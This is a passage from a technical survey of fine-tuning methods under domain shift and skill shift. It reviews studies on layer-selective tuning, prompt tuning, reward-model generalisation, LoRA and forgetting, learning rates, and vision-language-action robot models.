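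They also tried to find the right layers to tune without testing each block. Their most successful method, Auto-RGN, divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights and gives layers with a high ratio a higher learning rate. It gave the highest rates to the damaged block, and it matched or beat full fine-tuning on the seven datasets. But on CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7% accuracy, 6 points below tuning the last layer alone.

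*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) checks such gradient-based choices more strictly by trying all 35 ways to choose three of a network's seven layer groups. Choosing by gradient size corrected a net 7 of the network's 453 test errors, while choosing the lowest-ranked groups added 13 to 20 errors. Gradients were therefore useful for identifying which layers to leave alone, but they did not identify the best ones to choose. The study recommends that anyone who claims to have found the right layers compare them with all the alternatives.

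Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues apply the idea to physics in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026). Their network predicts the flow of air around a wing section much faster than a conventional simulation. They trained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes and fine-tuned it on 1,000 simulations of another. In one version the equations stayed the same, which makes the change a domain shift. In the other, the simulations also modelled the point where smooth flow becomes turbulent, so the same shape and speed now give a different flow. This adds a skill shift to the domain shift. They spent the 1,000 simulations either on many shapes or on many flight conditions for fewer shapes. The errors in predicted lift were:

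| Weights trained | New shapes, many shapes | New shapes, fewer shapes | New shapes and physics, many shapes | New shapes and physics, fewer shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, from a random start | 0.0453 | 0.0537 | 0.0528 | 0.0605 |
| Last layer and normalisation layers (0.05%) | 0.0478 | 0.0566 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Added adapter, old weights frozen | 0.0353 | 0.0412 | 0.0464 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (the decoder) | 0.0358 | 0.0399 | 0.0479 | 0.0493 |
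| All, from the pre-trained weights | 0.0329 | 0.0387 | 0.0421 | 0.0478 |

Full fine-tuning was best in all four columns, unlike in the 2022 experiments. Tuning only the output end did no better than discarding the pre-trained weights, even when the physics had changed. This does not directly contradict the CIFAR-Flip result, because the shapes had changed too. The frozen features were still useful, since the same adapter had an error of 0.0412 on the pre-trained network and 0.1117 on a random frozen one. The results of tuning at different depths did not distinguish the two kinds of shift. With the added physics, the advantage of full fine-tuning over the adapter grew when the data covered many shapes and shrank when they covered fewer, so Pochinapeddi and colleagues draw no trend from it. They did not try tuning only the early layers, which the 2022 results favor for changed inputs.

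The kind of shift affected how much data pre-training saved. When fine-tuned on 1,000 simulations, the pre-trained network was as accurate as one trained from scratch on 3.25 times as many if only the shapes had changed, and 2.58 times as many if the physics had changed too. With 5,000 simulations, the factor was 1.56 if only the shapes had changed and 1.86 if the physics had changed too.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, look for domain shift inside vision-language models that plan a car's path from camera images and text. They pair similar scenes from the original city and a new one. While the model processes the scene from the new city, they replace its internal representation of the image (or of the text) at one layer with the one from the original city, and measure how many metres the planned path moves. A large movement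 marks a layer where the difference between the cities affects the plan.

In all three models the image had a large effect in the earliest layers, which fits the 2022 finding that tuning early layers works best when the inputs change. In two models the text had the larger effect in the middle layers, and the last layers had little effect. In the third, PaliGemma2, the image dominated in 25 of the 26 layers. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention, which lets image positions keep exchanging information at every layer.

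This method may reveal more about the models than about the shift. Swapping the image at the first layer replaces all of the model's information about the scene, so it is almost guaranteed to have a large effect. The layers were also nearly the same for Boston and Singapore as for Pittsburgh and Miami. Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, so the correct path for a similar scene may differ, which is partly a skill shift. Pittsburgh and Miami have no such difference, so the layers should have differed between the two pairs if depth revealed the kind of shift.

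Cui and colleagues also understate the margin of error for each score. They give 0.6 metres, but their formula with their own numbers gives 2.7 metres, more than the whole range of the scores. That formula is a worst-case bound, however, and the close agreement between the two pairs of cities is better evidence that the scores are stable.

They then used the scores to choose a treatment for each layer. They made image features from the two cities more alike in the layers where the image mattered, used LoRA where the text mattered, and left the other layers unchanged. In Singapore, PaliGemma2's average error was 4.19 metres with this method, 4.32 with surgical fine-tuning, 4.45 with no adaptation and 4.62 with LoRA on every layer. For another model, the method beat surgical fine-tuning by only 1.5 centimetres. In Miami, one of the models did slightly better with no adaptation (4.95 metres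 against 4.98). As in 2022, choosing layers was better than treating them all alike, but most of the error in the new city remained.

The closest match to the 2022 pattern comes from robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) trained one region of the network at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five models, changing the scene's appearance moved the vision encoder most, changing the wording of instructions moved the language part most, and introducing new objects moved both the vision encoder and the part that outputs actions. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is only a proxy for how much a region needs tuning, since its weights can move far without improving the robot's behaviour.

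## Language models given new contexts and new skills

Language models face both domain shift and skill shift. A model fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia articles may have to answer questions about school textbooks, which changes the inputs but not the skill. A general model that has to learn medical calculations needs a new skill. Language models that write their answers have one advantage over the two-layer model. They keep their pre-trained output layer, which scores every possible next token, so fine-tuning does not start from a random head. CLIP has the same advantage when fine-tuning starts from its zero-shot head, but it still lost accuracy on paintings and sketches.

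### Training a prompt instead of the model

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* included an early test of robustness in text. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Prompt tuning puts extra embeddings in front of the input and trains only those, while all the model's weights stay frozen. For the largest version of Google's T5 language model, which has 11 billion parameters, five extra embeddings amount to 20,480 trained numbers. Unlike linear probing, prompt tuning doesn't train the head. The features can still change, because the frozen layers process the extra embeddings together with the input.

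The researchers trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on six other datasets with no further training. In all of them the answer is a phrase from the passage. The right phrase for a given question and passage is the same whichever dataset they come from, so this is a domain shift. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The means and standard deviations were:

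| Test set | Source of the passages | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical texts | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |

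Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, with a lead of 12.5 points on TextbookQA. The two methods did equally well on SQuAD, so that lead isn't due to a difference in in-distribution accuracy. Prompt tuning also had the higher average over all six datasets, 71.7 against 69.7, but without TextbookQA the averages are 72.7 for prompt tuning and 72.8 for full fine-tuning.

The study also used two datasets of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the two sentences mean the same thing. One contains questions from the website Quora and the other contains sentences from news articles. After training on the Quora questions, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy on the news sentences and full fine-tuning reached 73.1%. After training on the news sentences, prompt tuning reached 75.4% on the Quora questions and full fine-tuning reached 74.9%, a difference smaller than the spread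 between runs.

The researchers explain the gain by arguing that a frozen model can't overfit by memorising particular words or misleading correlations in the training set. This explanation is closer to simplicity bias than to feature distortion. They tested neither mechanism, and freezing the weights should help under both.

### Reward models on new skills and new contexts

Developers training a reward model, which scores answers, may have no labels for the data that matter most. People can mark good and bad answers to easy questions but may be unable to judge answers to very hard ones, so developers rely on the reward model to generalise. Clymer and colleagues created 69 distribution shifts to study this and put 15 of the hardest into a benchmark called GENIES.

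In one experiment, the last layer of LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, was replaced with a randomly initialized layer that outputs a single score. The model was then tuned on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one better than the other, and tested on whether it gave the better response the higher score on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

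Two of their eight categories come close to the distinction between skill shift and domain shift. Pairs in the skill category move between tasks such as recalling facts and solving puzzles. Pairs in the context category keep the skill and change the setting. For example:

| Category | Tuned on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Skill | Cooking | Mathematics |
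| Skill | Visual-pattern puzzles | US history |
| Context | Mathematics questions | Writing a fictional character who is good at mathematics |
| Context | US history in textbooks | US history in fiction |

As with any instruction, all of these become domain shifts if the instruction counts as part of the input.

The untuned model already does well on some of these datasets if it simply prefers the response it finds more probable. Clymer and colleagues therefore report the gain over this baseline as a share of what the model could achieve:

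differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy after tuning on the source data, Z is the baseline accuracy, and T is the best accuracy from tuning on the target data.

Changing the skill did surprisingly little harm in some cases. After LoRA tuning on Python problems, the model chose the better response for 84% of the US history questions, which was 87% of what it could achieve. However, the tuning may have contributed little to the features behind this success. Across all the shifts, the tuned model and the untuned baseline agreed on 70% of the test examples, and datasets that were easy for one tended to be easy for the other (a correlation of 0.7). The Python-tuned model also scored only 42% when the instructions asked for wrong answers, although the model could reach 95% after tuning on such examples, so it had not reliably learned to prefer the response that follows the instruction.

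Clymer and colleagues compared LoRA with prompt tuning, with examples placed in the prompt, and with four methods that find a direction in the frozen model's internal representations. They did not test full fine-tuning. The best of the four, Mass Mean Shift (MMS), averages the representations of good responses and of bad ones and takes the difference. It then prefers whichever new response lies further in that direction. Like linear probing, it changes nothing inside the model. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) does something similar with the question of whether the response follows the instruction, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The benchmark includes one context pair and two skill pairs, with these differential elicitation scores in points:

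| Pair | LoRA | MMS | CRA | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context: history textbooks to history in fiction | 26 | 25 | 27 | −22 |
| Skill: mathematics to online debates | 28 | 24 | 9 | 19 |
| Skill: visual-pattern puzzles to US history | 5 | 17 | 29 | −17 |

LoRA did as well as the frozen methods on the context pair, where we would expect frozen features to have an advantage based on the image results. The two skill pairs gave opposite results. The debate data are also unreliable, because a student who checked 23 of the examples agreed with only 14 of the labels.

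The averages over all 15 shifts are closer to the image results. MMS scored 12 points, LoRA 4 and prompt tuning −1, out of a possible 48. When tuning and test data came from the same distribution, LoRA did better than MMS, with 94% accuracy against 86%. But Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 shifts partly because standard tuning generalised badly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage. At least half of MMS's lead also comes from a single pair, in which the better response is always the shorter one in the tuning data and the longer one in the test data. LoRA scored 0 on this pair and MMS 63, but even a random direction scored 52. Over the much broader group of shifts that includes the skill and context categories, LoRA and MMS both averaged 7 points. Prompt tuning averaged −6, so its success on TextbookQA does not carry over to reward models.

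### LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

GENIES gives the model no examples of the new skill. In most practical uses, developers have examples and want the model to learn the new skill without losing the skills it already has. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* with Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers.

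In this setup, LoRA's correction to a weight matrix is 2AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with r = 16 trains under 1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

The tests of the new skill were 164 Python problems for code and 1,319 school-level word problems for mathematics. For the old skills, Biderman and colleagues averaged three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The table gives percentages after 20 billion tokens of raw text or four passes (epochs) over the questions and answers:

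| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 256 | LoRA, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | New skill | 26.3 | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| | Old skills | 54.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Raw mathematics | New skill | 29.3 | 20.2 | 15.8 |
| | Old skills | 61.8 | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Code questions | New skill | 47.0 | 49.8 | 35.8 |
| | Old skills | 51.2 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics questions | New skill | 64.2 | 62.5 | 58.0 |
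| | Old skills | 59.0 | 59.9 | 61.6 |

On raw code, full fine-tuning learned more of the new skill than LoRA and lost more of the old ones, as the paper's title suggests. But on raw mathematics, full fine-tuning learned 9 points more than rank-256 LoRA and forgot no more. On code questions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot far less. Full fine-tuning needed eight epochs to reach 49.7%, and by then its score on the old skills had fallen to 44.6%. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

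"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" suggests that mathematics needs a lower rank than code because problems written in English are a smaller domain shift from the pre-training data. In the terms used here, both tasks require a skill the model partly lacks, but pre-training supplied different amounts of it. This matters because a method that protects the old model also limits what the model can learn. At rank 16, 20 billion tokens of mathematical text raised the score on word problems from 14.5% to only 15.8%.

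LoRA's limit on rank is a plausible cause. Biderman and colleagues measured how full fine-tuning on raw code changed the weight matrices. For one matrix they examined closely, reproducing 90% of the variance in the change required a rank above 1,500. Low-rank LoRA can't make such a change, but a different solution of lower rank might work as well, and rank 256 did on code questions. Forgetting was about as severe with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to prevent overfitting, as with ordinary full fine-tuning.

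Forgetting was milder after training on a broad mixture of conversations, reasoning, science and code. Full fine-tuning scored 66.0% on the old skills after two epochs and 62.1% after six, while rank-16 LoRA scored 65.0% and 65.7%. Concept forgetting in CLIP was also smallest after training on varied images.

### The learning rate

Biderman and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method, judging it by the new skill. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from learning rates that were too high. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.) They trained three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations, in which the model reads a patient note and works out, for example, a risk score. The general score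 averages tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming, leaving out tests on which the original model was weak. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Method | Medical, rate 1×10⁻⁶ | General, rate 1×10⁻⁶ | Medical, rate 5×10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5×10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on weight changes (L2) | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
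| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Token reweighting (TALR) | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With the lower learning rate, full fine-tuning scored 2.4 points lower on the medical task but kept 31 more points of general ability. It also beat weight averaging at the higher rate on both measures. But a lower rate is not always better. When Lin and colleagues taught mathematics to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, the best rate was 5×10⁻⁶, and 5×10⁻⁷ was too low for the model to learn the new task well.

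The LoRA row is not a fair test of LoRA, because both learning rates in the table are probably far too low for it. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, often between 5×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁴. Xia's LoRA models had the same problem at the lowest rate, where they barely learned the pet breeds. One of the three models also scored the same 12.4% on general ability with LoRA at both rates, which suggests a fault in those runs more than forgetting.

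Lin and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the effect of the learning rate. Let Δ be the improvement on the new task, measured in the model's loss, and let λ, between 0 and 1, be how far each step moves the model's predictions towards the training answers. The loss on general text then rises by at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. For the same improvement, smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the bound allows some forgetting at any learning rate. The proof replaces gradient descent with a simpler update that blends the model's current probabilities with the target ones. It also gives only an upper limit, and a model can forget much less than the limit allows.

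Both constants depend mostly on the tokens to which the model gives low probability. Most tokens in the medical answers were easy for the models, even though their final answers were usually wrong. The hard ones included facts such as the factor for converting one drug dose into another. This observation led to TALR, a reweighting method that multiplies each token's loss by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability the model currently gives the token. With τ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. Hard tokens gain weight as the model learns them. At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than ordinary fine-tuning but lost 1.6 points on the medical task. Its results depend on choosing τ well, and it chooses a new value for each batch of examples. With τ fixed at 1, one model reached at most 21.7% on the medical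 task, compared with 58.3% when τ could vary.

The choice of test also affects how much forgetting a study finds. Lin and colleagues saw much less harm from high learning rates on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense than on tests that require long answers. Biderman and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests for the old skills, so they may have underestimated how much full fine-tuning harms those skills.

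### Changed inputs and unseen skills in one experiment

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested changed inputs and new skills on the same kind of model, Qwen3-4B. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final result, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The problems concern data structures, such as lists and trees of numbers. An atomic problem asks for one operation, such as inserting a number into a list, while a composed problem asks for a sequence of insertions and deletions.

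For the changed inputs, He and colleagues kept the skill fixed and varied the structure of the problems:

- In one task the model builds a graph by linking every two numbers that differ by more than a threshold. The threshold was 30 in training and 10 or 50 in the test. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the model has to link about half of all pairs in training, 81% at a threshold of 10, and 25% at 50.
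- In the other task it builds a search tree, where smaller numbers go to the left and larger ones to the right. The test trees were more lopsided or more balanced than the training trees.

The trained model did better than the original on every variant, but by less on sparse graphs and lopsided trees, which seem harder to work through. The prompts describe the rules of each task, so the threshold appears to be part of the input, which makes this a domain shift.

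To test unseen skills, He and colleagues changed both tasks from single numbers to points in two dimensions. The tree task then requires splitting the points along one coordinate at a time, and the graph task requires computing distances between points. Training on the one-dimensional versions helped only a little, while training on the two-dimensional versions helped much more. They also rewrote the original tasks as stories about patients booking appointments and spaceships travelling between planets, and the gains were again modest. These stories resemble the context shifts in GENIES because the underlying operations stay the same, but the model also has to work out which operations to use.

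Their main finding concerns a case between the two. A composed problem needs only familiar skills, yet training on atomic problems did little for it, whereas training on composed problems helped with both kinds. He and colleagues prove a bound that explains the difficulty:

probability of a wrong final answer ≤ C · ε

ε is the error rate on atomic problems. C is the largest value, over all situations that can arise, of the expected number of times a situation occurs in a composed problem (as long as no mistake has happened) divided by its frequency in atomic training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a problem has 20 steps and ε is 1%. If atomic training covers the situations in the same proportions as the composed problems do, C is 20 and the bound is 20%. If one situation makes up 10% of the steps but only 1% of atomic training, C is at least 2 / 0.01 = 200, and the bound guarantees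 nothing. Composing skills therefore brings a domain shift at the level of single steps, because each step receives inputs that earlier steps produced.

He and colleagues also trained the model on worked solutions instead of rewards. It did well on problems of the same length as those in training but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

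### Comparison with the image results

For domain shift, the text evidence agrees with the image evidence but is weaker. The linear probe beat full fine-tuning by 6.9 points on average over the ten image shifts, and prompt tuning beat it by 2 points over the six question-answering datasets. For both images and text, full fine-tuning could do better when the new data resembled the fine-tuning data, as on CIFAR-10.1 and perhaps on DROP, which uses Wikipedia passages like those in SQuAD.

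Language and vision results agree more closely when the skill is new. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on tumour images, for which CLIP had almost no usable rule, and it beat low-rank LoRA on code and mathematics. Weight averaging raised CLIP's accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images, but it greatly reduced what language models learned about medical calculations. CLIP could already classify 68% of ImageNet images before fine-tuning, whereas the language models started the medical task with low scores. On iWildCam, where CLIP also started close to zero, averaging the weights of the medium-sized model did worse than full fine-tuning, as it did on the medical task.

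Penalties on change worked less well for text than for images. Lin and colleagues' L2 penalty and their penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities both barely reduced forgetting at the higher learning rate. They gave the output penalty a coefficient of only 0.001, so a stronger one might have helped.

None of these five studies measured how far the features of familiar and unfamiliar texts moved, so we can't tell from them whether distortion caused the losses. Tomihari and Sato measured feature changes directly in RoBERTa, a text model, and found that probing first reduced them. The reward models in GENIES would suit a test of LP-FT because they start from a random head, but Clymer and colleagues did not include that method.

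## Vision-language models trained to control robots

A robot that follows written instructions has to turn camera images and a sentence such as "put the spoon in the bin" into motor commands. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA) that does this, many developers take a vision-language model that already answers questions about images and fine-tune it on recordings of people steering robots. The skill shift is larger here than in the earlier cases because the web images and text used for pre-training contain almost no motor commands.

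### New inputs and a new rule

The input x usually consists of images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and sometimes the positions of the robot's joints. The output is a short sequence of actions. A typical action has seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it.

The new images are a domain shift. A camera on a robot's wrist takes pictures unlike most of those on the web, but a spoon in them is still a spoon. The actions are a skill shift, since the model had no earlier rule for choosing them. We can separate the two by splitting the correct behaviour into factors:

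P(a|x) = Σ_g P(g|x) · P(a|g, x)

Here a is the action and g is a goal such as "grasp the spoon". P(g|x) depends on recognising objects and understanding the sentence, which the vision-language model can already do. P(a|g, x) describes how to move the arm towards that goal, which the model has to learn. The network has no separate part for each factor, so training that improves the movements can damage the choice of goal.

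### What robot training loses

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) measures this damage with a test that makes the movement as easy as possible. A simulated robot arm faces two pictures and has to put a cube on the one that fits the instruction. The 1,720 questions come from existing tests for vision-language models. Each question runs twice with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always picks the same side scores 50%. For comparison, vision-language models answered in text whether they saw the right picture and where it was.

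OpenVLA is a VLA built from the vision-language model Prismatic, and π0 is one built from PaliGemma. The developers of Magma, another VLA, kept training it on images and language alongside robot data. The scores for seven of the twelve categories were:

| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA (action) | PaliGemma (text) | π0 (action) | Magma (action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 47 | 86 | 89 |
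| Shape | 85 | 64 | 48 | 49 | 81 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 49 | 48 | 80 |
| Time | 96 | 49 | 51 | 48 | 77 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 48 | 38 | 94 |
| Living world | 82 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 |

OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colours and lost most of the rest, at least when choosing actions. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues found that VLAs typically score 20 to 40 points below their source models. But π0's source model, PaliGemma, scored about 50% on everything, including colours, while π0 identified colours 86% of the time. The text questions evidently didn't bring out what PaliGemma knows, so we can't tell from this test how much π0 lost.

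*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in an earlier test with eight kinds of symbol. Prismatic and OpenVLA both scored 69% on colours. Prismatic scored 62% on both public-information signs and weather symbols, while OpenVLA scored 24% on the signs and 32% on the weather symbols. The researchers suspect that models forget subjects missing from robot recordings but keep their knowledge of colours because robots need it.

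A VLA with low scores may still have the knowledge, since it may recognise the right picture and fail to move towards it. To test this, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's internal representations to predict the correct side. On average over the categories they probed, the best layer in π0's vision-language part reached 65.0% and the best layer in its action part 55.4%, compared with 68.7% and 64.6% for OpenVLA. Picking the best of many layers inflates these numbers somewhat, but they suggest that some of the information remains in the middle of the network and weakens before it reaches the actions. CLIP's zero-shot losses were similar in that its image features kept more information than the classifier could use.

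### Stopping the action module's gradients

One suspected cause of the damage is the module that produces the actions. A large vision-language model can output actions as tokens, but this is slow. A version of π0 that works this way needs about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. The standard π0 adds a smaller network, the action expert, which uses attention to read the internal representations of the larger model, called the backbone.

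The action expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes the correct action sequence a with random noise ω,

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

and teaches the expert to predict the difference ω − a from the mixture, the images and the instruction. To act, the expert starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps.

The expert starts with random weights, and in ordinary training, gradients from its errors pass through those weights into the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that developed π0, describes π0 picking up a piece of trash when told to clear away a spoon. Freezing the backbone would protect it, but the frozen version scored 0% because pre-training had not given the backbone the features that robot control needs.

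Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone learn from a different signal:

1. A compression method called FAST turns each action sequence into a few dozen discrete tokens. The backbone learns to predict them as it would predict the next words of a text.
2. The action expert learns the same actions as continuous numbers. It reads the backbone's representations, but training blocks its gradients from flowing back into them.
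3. The backbone also keeps training on captions, questions about images and similar data.
4. When the robot acts, only the expert produces actions, so the slow tokens are unnecessary.

The block sits in the attention layers. The expert's new representation is

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

where V_b and V_a are the values that the backbone and the expert supply, and P_ab and P_aa are the expert's attention weights on them. The operator sg (stop-gradient) passes V_b on unchanged but treats its derivative as zero. The backbone's part of the computation of P_ab gets the same treatment. The discrete tokens and the continuous actions can't attend to each other, so neither side can copy the other's answer.

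In the two-layer linear model, every change to the features passes through the head, so a random head pushes them in directions unrelated to the task. The action expert corresponds to that head. LP-FT gives the head a good starting point, whereas insulation prevents the expert from changing the backbone. The backbone still changes through the token loss, but that loss uses an output layer that is pre-trained rather than random. A model that reuses the backbone's own weights for continuous actions, with only small random layers at the edges, followed instructions better than π0, which supports the idea that the random module causes the harm.

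The linear model also shows why the tokens matter. In its skill-shift version, with training data in both directions, the best head on the unchanged feature was 0, which outputs 0 for every input. Suppose we add a second output, standing in for the tokens, with its own small positive head. We train it on the same labels and let only this output change the feature. The feature then learns the new rule, and an insulated head that reads it gets every prediction right. Without the second output, the feature doesn't change, so the insulated head stays useless.

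Driess and colleagues tested the method on real robots. It did better than the other methods at putting household items in drawers in rooms it had not seen, where versions that let the expert's gradients through had trouble following instructions. When they trained on data from many robots, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table. The advantage was small on a public set of tabletop tasks, where insulation scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and the version of π0 that writes tokens scored 0.45, each ±0.09.

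Stopping the gradients was not always necessary. On the table-clearing task, a version that let them through also followed instructions well, as long as it kept training on images and language.

### Insulation without action tokens

The experiments by Driess and colleagues didn't separate the effect of blocking gradients from the effect of the action tokens. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, using a model that plans a car's path. They trained four versions, with or without action tokens and with the action expert's gradients either blocked from the backbone (insulated) or allowed into it (coupled). All four kept training on image questions and driving explanations.

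They first compared the predicted paths with recorded ones. With tokens, insulated and coupled models had similar errors. Without tokens, the coupled model's average error was 26% lower on ordinary scenes and 24% lower on unusual ones. They then let the models drive in a simulator, on 827 scenes with five runs each, and repeated the experiment with simulated robot arms. The table gives average progress along the route or through the task, in percent:

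| Setting | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained together | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Driving, backbone trained first | 64.8 | 64.6 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| Driving, expert trained first | 59.7 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Robot arm, π0.5 design | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

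Insulation without tokens did worst in every row, as the linear model predicts, because nothing then teaches the backbone which features the actions need. Using either tokens or coupling recovered much of the lost performance, and in the first row coupling without tokens did as well as insulation with them.

Coupling usually scored higher than insulation even with tokens, which is harder to reconcile with the case for insulation. The row with the expert trained first is the closest match to LP-FT, since the expert learns on a frozen backbone for 100,000 steps before the two train together. If the expert's random initialization were the main problem, training it first should have helped the coupled models most. With tokens, this order scored 62.5%, against 70.3% for training both together from the start, and without tokens there was no difference. However, the total number of steps was the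 same, so the backbone trained for a third fewer steps.

Driess and colleagues could still be right about instructions despite these results. All the driving models trained on images and language throughout, which may have protected the backbone, and progress along a route is a poor measure of whether a model follows a request for a spoon. Among the models with tokens, the insulated and coupled versions wrote driving explanations of nearly the same quality (64.7% and 64.9% passed an automatic judge), but the coupled versions caused more collisions when one part had trained first. Hancock, Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller gaps in the table could be chance, and they tested only in simulation.

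### Actions written as text

Another way to avoid a random module is to add no module. In *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its movements in ordinary words and numbers. The researchers used Google's Gemini to rewrite recordings from one kind of robot arm as series of subtasks, each with a rough plan ("move down and slightly forward") and a list of distances. They then trained Gemma-3, a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters, on this text using only LoRA.

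To see what the text contributed, they also trained a version in which ten rarely used tokens replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the actions. The scores on six of the twelve tests of image understanding were:

| Test | Gemma-3 before | Actions as text | Actions as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| MMStar (general) | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
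| DocVQA (documents) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

The text version kept at least 85% of the original score on every test. The version with rare tokens kept nearly as much on most of them, so LoRA accounts for most of the retention. OpenVLA scored 0 on ten of the twelve tests. These scores exaggerate how much knowledge it lost, because a model trained to output only action codes may no longer write answers.

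The wording of the actions mattered more in the tests on the robot. When asked in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi to pick up a carrot, the text version did much better than OpenVLA. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the text version succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, compared with 30% for the version with rare tokens. The two versions performed more similarly on simple, familiar tasks, where OpenVLA, which was trained on far more robot data, did best.

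Does text shrink the skill shift, or does it only change the format of the output? Let P₀ be the model's rule before robot training. Its average surprise at the correct action splits into two parts:

mean of −log P₀(a|x) = H + KL(P ‖ P₀)

H is the unpredictability of the correct actions, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's old rule is from the new one. Writing the same actions in a different notation leaves H unchanged but can change the divergence. Before any robot training, Gemma gave actions written as text a much higher probability than actions written in rare tokens, so by this measure using text reduces the shift.

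Part of this gain comes only from the format, though. A language model assigns a higher probability to a tidy list of numbers than to a string of rare tokens, even if the numbers are wrong. To show that the model has already learned something about movement, we would need to compare the probabilities it assigns to right and wrong distances.

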